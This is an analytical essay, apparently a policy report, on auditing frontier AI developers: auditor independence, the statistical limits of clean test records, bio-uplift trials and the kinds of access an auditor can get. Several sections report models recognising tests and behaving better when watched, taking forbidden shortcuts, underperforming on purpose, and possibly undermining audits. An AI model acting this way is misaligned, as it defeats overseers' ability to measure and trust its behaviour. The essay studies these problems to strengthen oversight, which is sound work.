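A developer can influence an auditor it doesn't pay. Most evaluations are still voluntary, so developers can set the timing and scope and limit what the evaluator may publish. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not get access to its next AI model. In the model above, V would then be the value of future access instead of future profit, and a non-profit whose donors expect it to study the newest AI models could care about it just as much.

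Rules on access and publication deal with this more directly than a pooled fund does. Anthropic proposes that evaluators see the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and publish a review explaining where they disagree. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticize the developer publicly, including for how it treated them. A regulator could add a right to access that doesn't depend on the findings of an evaluator's last report. Evaluators already get some access without being paid by the developer. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes a donor-funded risk report for which METR had inside access at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

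Private auditors, like government testers, may also be influenced by the hope of a later job with a developer, or by shares in a former employer that they can't yet sell. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers in either direction. In such a small field, a broad rule could do more harm than good. Suppose an evaluator has 40 specialists, ten of whom left various developers in the past two years. A two-year ban on all audit work would remove a quarter of its specialists. Banning the ten only from auditing their former employers would let them all audit other developers, and a separate rule could require them to sell any shares first.

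### The dispute over effective altruism

Some critics object to the evaluators' beliefs and friendships more than to their funding. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to leading AI companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

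METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face became part of the argument over auditor independence. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials also say that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at developers are well suited to testing their models.

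The critics have a reasonable point about appearances. People in any industry would worry if an investigator's close relative joined the company's board soon after the investigation, even if the relationship had no effect on the findings. Evaluators who share the same friends, donors and fears may also fail to question one another's assumptions. But the two complaints suggest opposite errors, since someone who expects a catastrophe may exaggerate a danger and someone with friends at the company may play it down. Neither complaint shows that a particular finding is wrong.

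Disclosure and a second opinion would help more than barring auditors for their beliefs, because the officials who judged those beliefs would have beliefs of their own. Investigators could step aside from cases that involve a relative's employer, and an evaluator with different donors and a different outlook could repeat the most important tests. METR's donors already range from the Pew Charitable Trusts to Longview Philanthropy, which has close links to effective altruism. METR has also published a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove.

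The six companies that signed the September accord have not agreed on any such rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai asks for minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, and independent checks on the quality of each assessor's work.

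Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and strict accreditation rules would probably help it against unaccredited competitors. The criticism of the accord is still correct, as anyone can confirm from the accord's text. But Desai's remedies would still let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. They also need to come soon, because the six companies have promised to hire their auditors by 31 December, and a company that has already signed a contract will have a reason to favour a definition of independence that its own auditor meets.

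## Can today's tests support an auditor's verdict?

Even a fully independent auditor can't report more than the evidence supports. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 tests on a model and finds no failures. Whether that justifies a favourable verdict depends on how rare failures need to be, whether the tests measure the real danger, and whether the model behaved as it would have outside a test.

### What a clean record proves

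If a model fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 1,000 tests without a failure, an auditor can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%.

Heavy use turns a small rate into a large number. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failures in real use by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. For a product with a million uses a day, the limits are:

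| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true number of failures could be zero in every row, but 1,000 clean tests can't rule out 3,000 a day. That many would be tolerable if the failures were clumsy wording, but disastrous if they were working instructions for a weapon.

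Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, checked eight sets of safety tests and found them large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Kaur disagrees with critics who conclude that safety benchmarks are almost worthless. The paper calculates how far a clean run, one with no harmful answers, should shift an auditor's odds between a given rate of harmful answers and half that rate. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 test prompts, a clean run shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14 if the higher rate is 1%, which is strong evidence, but by a factor of only 1.3 if the higher rate is 0.1%. For harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean tests would shift the odds by less than a factor of two.

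These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If an auditor runs 50 scenarios 20 times each, the 1,000 results may provide little more evidence than 50 would, in which case the limit rises from 0.3% to about 6%. Real use also includes attackers, who search for weak points rather than choosing requests at random. Once one of them publishes a weak point, thousands of people can cause the same failure on the same day.

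AI agents that work through many steps create a further difficulty. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) explains that a clean record puts an upper limit on the risk of a long campaign only under some assumption about how far each failure sets the agent back. Suppose a break-in has three stages and an agent has a 5% chance of completing each one. If it has to start again after every failure, it succeeds on average once in 8,000 attempts, so 1,000 attempts would probably all fail. If it can keep its progress and retry the stage it is on, it needs an average of only 60 tries to complete all three.

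OpenAI has made good progress on the problem of unrepresentative tests. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), its researchers took about 1.3 million recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer from each and had a new model write its own. They tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour and estimated how often each would occur after release. Their estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, though a few were much further off. The method can't measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, a rate that would still mean five failures a day if the model handled a million messages daily. Past conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that no earlier model had.

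For rarer dangers, a skilled attacker can provide more evidence than a longer list of questions. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a method that breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. When the harm rate in question is 0.1%, one failed attack of this kind is as informative as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary test questions. An attack that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often provides no evidence. To learn a method's real success rates, an auditor would have to try it on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

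### Whether the test measures the harm

Leading AI models outscore experts on several biology benchmarks, but these are mostly expert-written questions. The danger is that a beginner with an AI model could do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading AI models, with safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Participants had to work out which methods and materials to use, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

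Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the group without AI (6.6%). Benchmark results had suggested that the AI group would have a large advantage. The chat records suggest it didn't because the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials, which beginners would have struggled to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

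An auditor still couldn't conclude that the models gave no help. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group to finish, so they recruited too few people for the low rates they found. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group did better on growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), although that difference could be due to chance. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

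A trial like this is expensive. The participants spent roughly 22,600 paid hours in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The trial took eight weeks, and the results appeared six months later. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the trial, and participants had access to Anthropic's new model for only the last few days.

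No auditor could run a trial like this for every release, but occasional trials could show which cheaper tests to trust. Kaur points out that medical researchers accept an indirect measure only if it predicts the outcome that matters in the patients concerned. Evaluators could similarly compare benchmark scores with what beginners achieve in the laboratory using the same models. Establishing a pattern would take several trials with models of different ability. Until then, a very low benchmark score is more useful to an auditor than a high one. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to guide a beginner, unless it is underperforming on purpose, but a model with a high score may or may not be able to.

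### Models that recognise a test

Models are increasingly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify records as tests or real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

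It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it has already influenced the results of some evaluations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises work by other researchers, who added or removed open models' written remarks about being in a test and found at most small effects on the models' answers. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and tentative experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The model took forbidden shortcuts in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when an added line told it that its task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version.

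Safety tests can also mislead an auditor by making a model look worse than it is in real work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results if the explanation was right and worsened them if it was wrong. A model may fail because it misunderstands the exercise, or because it thinks that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

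A clean result loses much of its value if the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It then fails only 0.02% of tests, and has an 82% chance of passing 1,000 in a row. The auditor would calculate that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, when the real rate is almost seven times that. More tests of the same kind would help very little, because the model would recognise nearly all of those too.

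Realistic tests are the best remedy so far for models recognising when they are being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, so it apparently couldn't tell the two apart. It recognised traditional benchmarks as tests almost every time. But ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to sabotage its developer or help build a weapon, so testers have to invent those situations, and models may recognise invented ones more easily.

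### What each kind of access adds

An auditor who can see more than the public can resolve some of these doubts.

| Source | What an auditor can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | How the product responds to the auditor's own requests | Unreleased models, and test results that the company left out |
| Internal data | How often failures occur in real use, and whether published results match the logs | Anything that staff didn't record or have deleted |
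| Model internals | Signs that a model recognised a test without writing so, and how it behaves when testers suppress them | Why managers released the model |
| Staff interviews | Who made a decision, and which warnings managers rejected | Failure rates, and anything staff don't know or are afraid to reveal |

When OpenAI researchers replayed recent private conversations to estimate how often a new model would behave badly, their estimates were wrong by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 when they used 100,000 public conversations from the WildChat collection. If the true rate of some bad behaviour were 10 in 100,000, an average error would give an estimate of about 6 or 17 with private data and 4 or 24 with public data. Outsiders can therefore produce useful estimates of common problems without the company's help, though they still need access to the new model to do so before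 its release.

Model internals matter most when a model might be hiding something. Anthropic reports that awareness of tests in its Mythos 5 model is "significant, and not always verbalized", so an auditor who reads only the model's written reasoning will miss some of it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic examined internal signals in Mythos 5.2 and linked test awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts from one set of behavioural tests. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. An auditor with the same access could repeat the tests while suppressing those signals, and publish the difference in behaviour.

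Interviews give an auditor good evidence about a company, though not about its model. If the records show that managers approved a release an hour after a worrying test result, the people involved can explain whether they had already fixed the problem or ignored it. The auditor can then check that explanation against the logs. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor, like a financial auditor, draw an adverse conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

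Rost doubts that access is enough to assess the most capable systems. COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, does about as well as untrained volunteers, so an expert could assess it if its owner revealed how it works. A frontier model that adjusts its behaviour during tests could mislead even an expert who has all its files. This is a serious warning about verdicts on a model's intentions, although Rost presents the wider argument as a hypothesis. It applies much less to verdicts on the company's conduct, such as whether it tested the model.

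### How long a result lasts

A model can also be out of date before the auditor has finished. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026, with at least two versions in between. Anthropic released version 5.1 of Fable and Mythos in early September 2026 and version 5.2 about nine weeks later. At that pace, if an evaluation takes six weeks and starts on the day of release, its results describe the newest model for only three weeks. Starting 30 days before release would extend that to about seven weeks. An audit that takes five months would finish after two newer models came out. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs are adding to the pressure on evaluators.

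An update doesn't cancel everything an auditor has found, however.

| Finding | After a model update | What else could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Lapses | Better tools or prompts for the same model |
| The filters stop most attacks | Needs a new test | A new jailbreak, or a looser filter |
| The model's files are well protected | Usually stands, if the new files are kept in the same place | A new data centre or a new method of theft |
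| Managers follow the release rules | Stands for the period examined | New managers or new rules |
| The company ran the tests it reported in March | Stands permanently | Evidence that someone altered the records |

New information can change a company's conclusion even about risks it has already assessed. With the release of version 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm by badly aligned models from "very low" to "low". It explained that recent reports of models' behavior in hacking tests had made it less certain.

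Automation can shorten the delay. Once a developer has built a system for replaying conversations, it can test each new model with little extra work, and an auditor could do the same with a fixed set of hacking tests. But old tests can't reveal a danger that nobody has thought to measure, so people still need time to explore each new model.

### Why the two highest levels aren't feasible yet

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that high assurance (AAL-3) might be ready by early 2027 and very high assurance (AAL-4) by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. At these levels an auditor must establish that nothing important is missing, which is much harder than checking what a company has provided. For example, an employee can switch off a safety filter in seconds or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, and the auditor would have to rule out both.

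An auditor can look for a secret model by checking records of computing use. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 1.3 × 10²⁷ in total over a year. To rule out a hidden training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the Illinois law starts to apply, the auditor would have to account for more than 92% of the chips' work. With a million chips, the figure rises to more than 99%.

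Secrecy is another obstacle, because the records that would convince a sceptic may also help a thief. The auditor also has to keep up with every important change at the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest several lines of research:

- **Proof of training:** records that are hard to forge would show how much computing power went into a model, and so limit the size of any model the company could be hiding.
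- **Zero-knowledge proofs:** with these cryptographic methods, a company could prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. They are still too slow for practical use at this scale.
- **Confidential testing:** Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that keeps the model secret from the tester and the test secret from the developer, but only with small models that weren't in public use.
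- **Fingerprinting:** an auditor would compare a model's answers over time to detect whether the company has changed it. Few researchers have studied whether this would also reveal a changed filter or instruction.
- **Attacks on the checks:** independent teams would try to fool all these systems before anyone relied on them.

Some simpler methods already exist. American regulators station inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants and the largest banks, and an AI company could likewise give auditors desks and the same access as its employees. Rewarding whistleblowers could uncover information missing from the records. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to try such methods now, although they doubt that all of them would work on a larger scale.

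AI models may themselves begin to undermine audits. In January, the team thought it would be "at least a few months" before AI systems could carry out very sophisticated plans to do so. Eleven months have passed, so auditors designing these checks should no longer count on having that time.

### Whether auditing should wait

The best argument for waiting is that a poor audit can be worse than none. Customers may take "no failures in 1,000 tests" as proof of safety, and a company may become less careful once it has a favourable report. Laws could also keep requiring today's tests after better ones exist.

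These are good reasons not to certify a frontier model as safe from rare catastrophes, but much weaker reasons to postpone audits of security, records and decision-making. The list of people who can copy a model's files is finite, so an auditor can check every name instead of estimating from a sample. The auditor can also compare published scores with the test log. Deciding whether managers followed a release rule takes some judgement, but it doesn't depend on whether the model recognised a test.

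Waiting for better tests also has drawbacks. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, an auditor could have inspected the isolation of OpenAI's test environment with existing methods. Auditors also learn by doing audits, so if no audits begin until the tests are good enough, few people will be able to use those tests.

Starting with the easier subjects has its own danger. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may examine whatever is easiest to read rather than what matters most for risk. A company with excellent records could still release a dangerous model. Auditors can reduce this danger by listing what they didn't examine as prominently as what they did.

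On balance, auditing should start now, but auditors should word their findings differently for different kinds of evidence. An auditor can give a verdict on a company's conduct, such as "The company broke its release rule in March." For a model's behaviour, the auditor should report a measurement with its limits, such as "no failures in 1,000 tests, which is compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%, and the model recognised most of the tests as tests". For rare catastrophes, the auditor will often have to report that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

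The FRONTIER Act would make that last answer difficult, because a licensed verifier would have to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Congress could let the verifier answer "not established" and specify what the developer must then do, such as limiting access until there is better evidence. Auditors under the September accord have an easier task, because they only assess whether a company's controls work as intended. They could start with the controls that keep a model inside its test environment.
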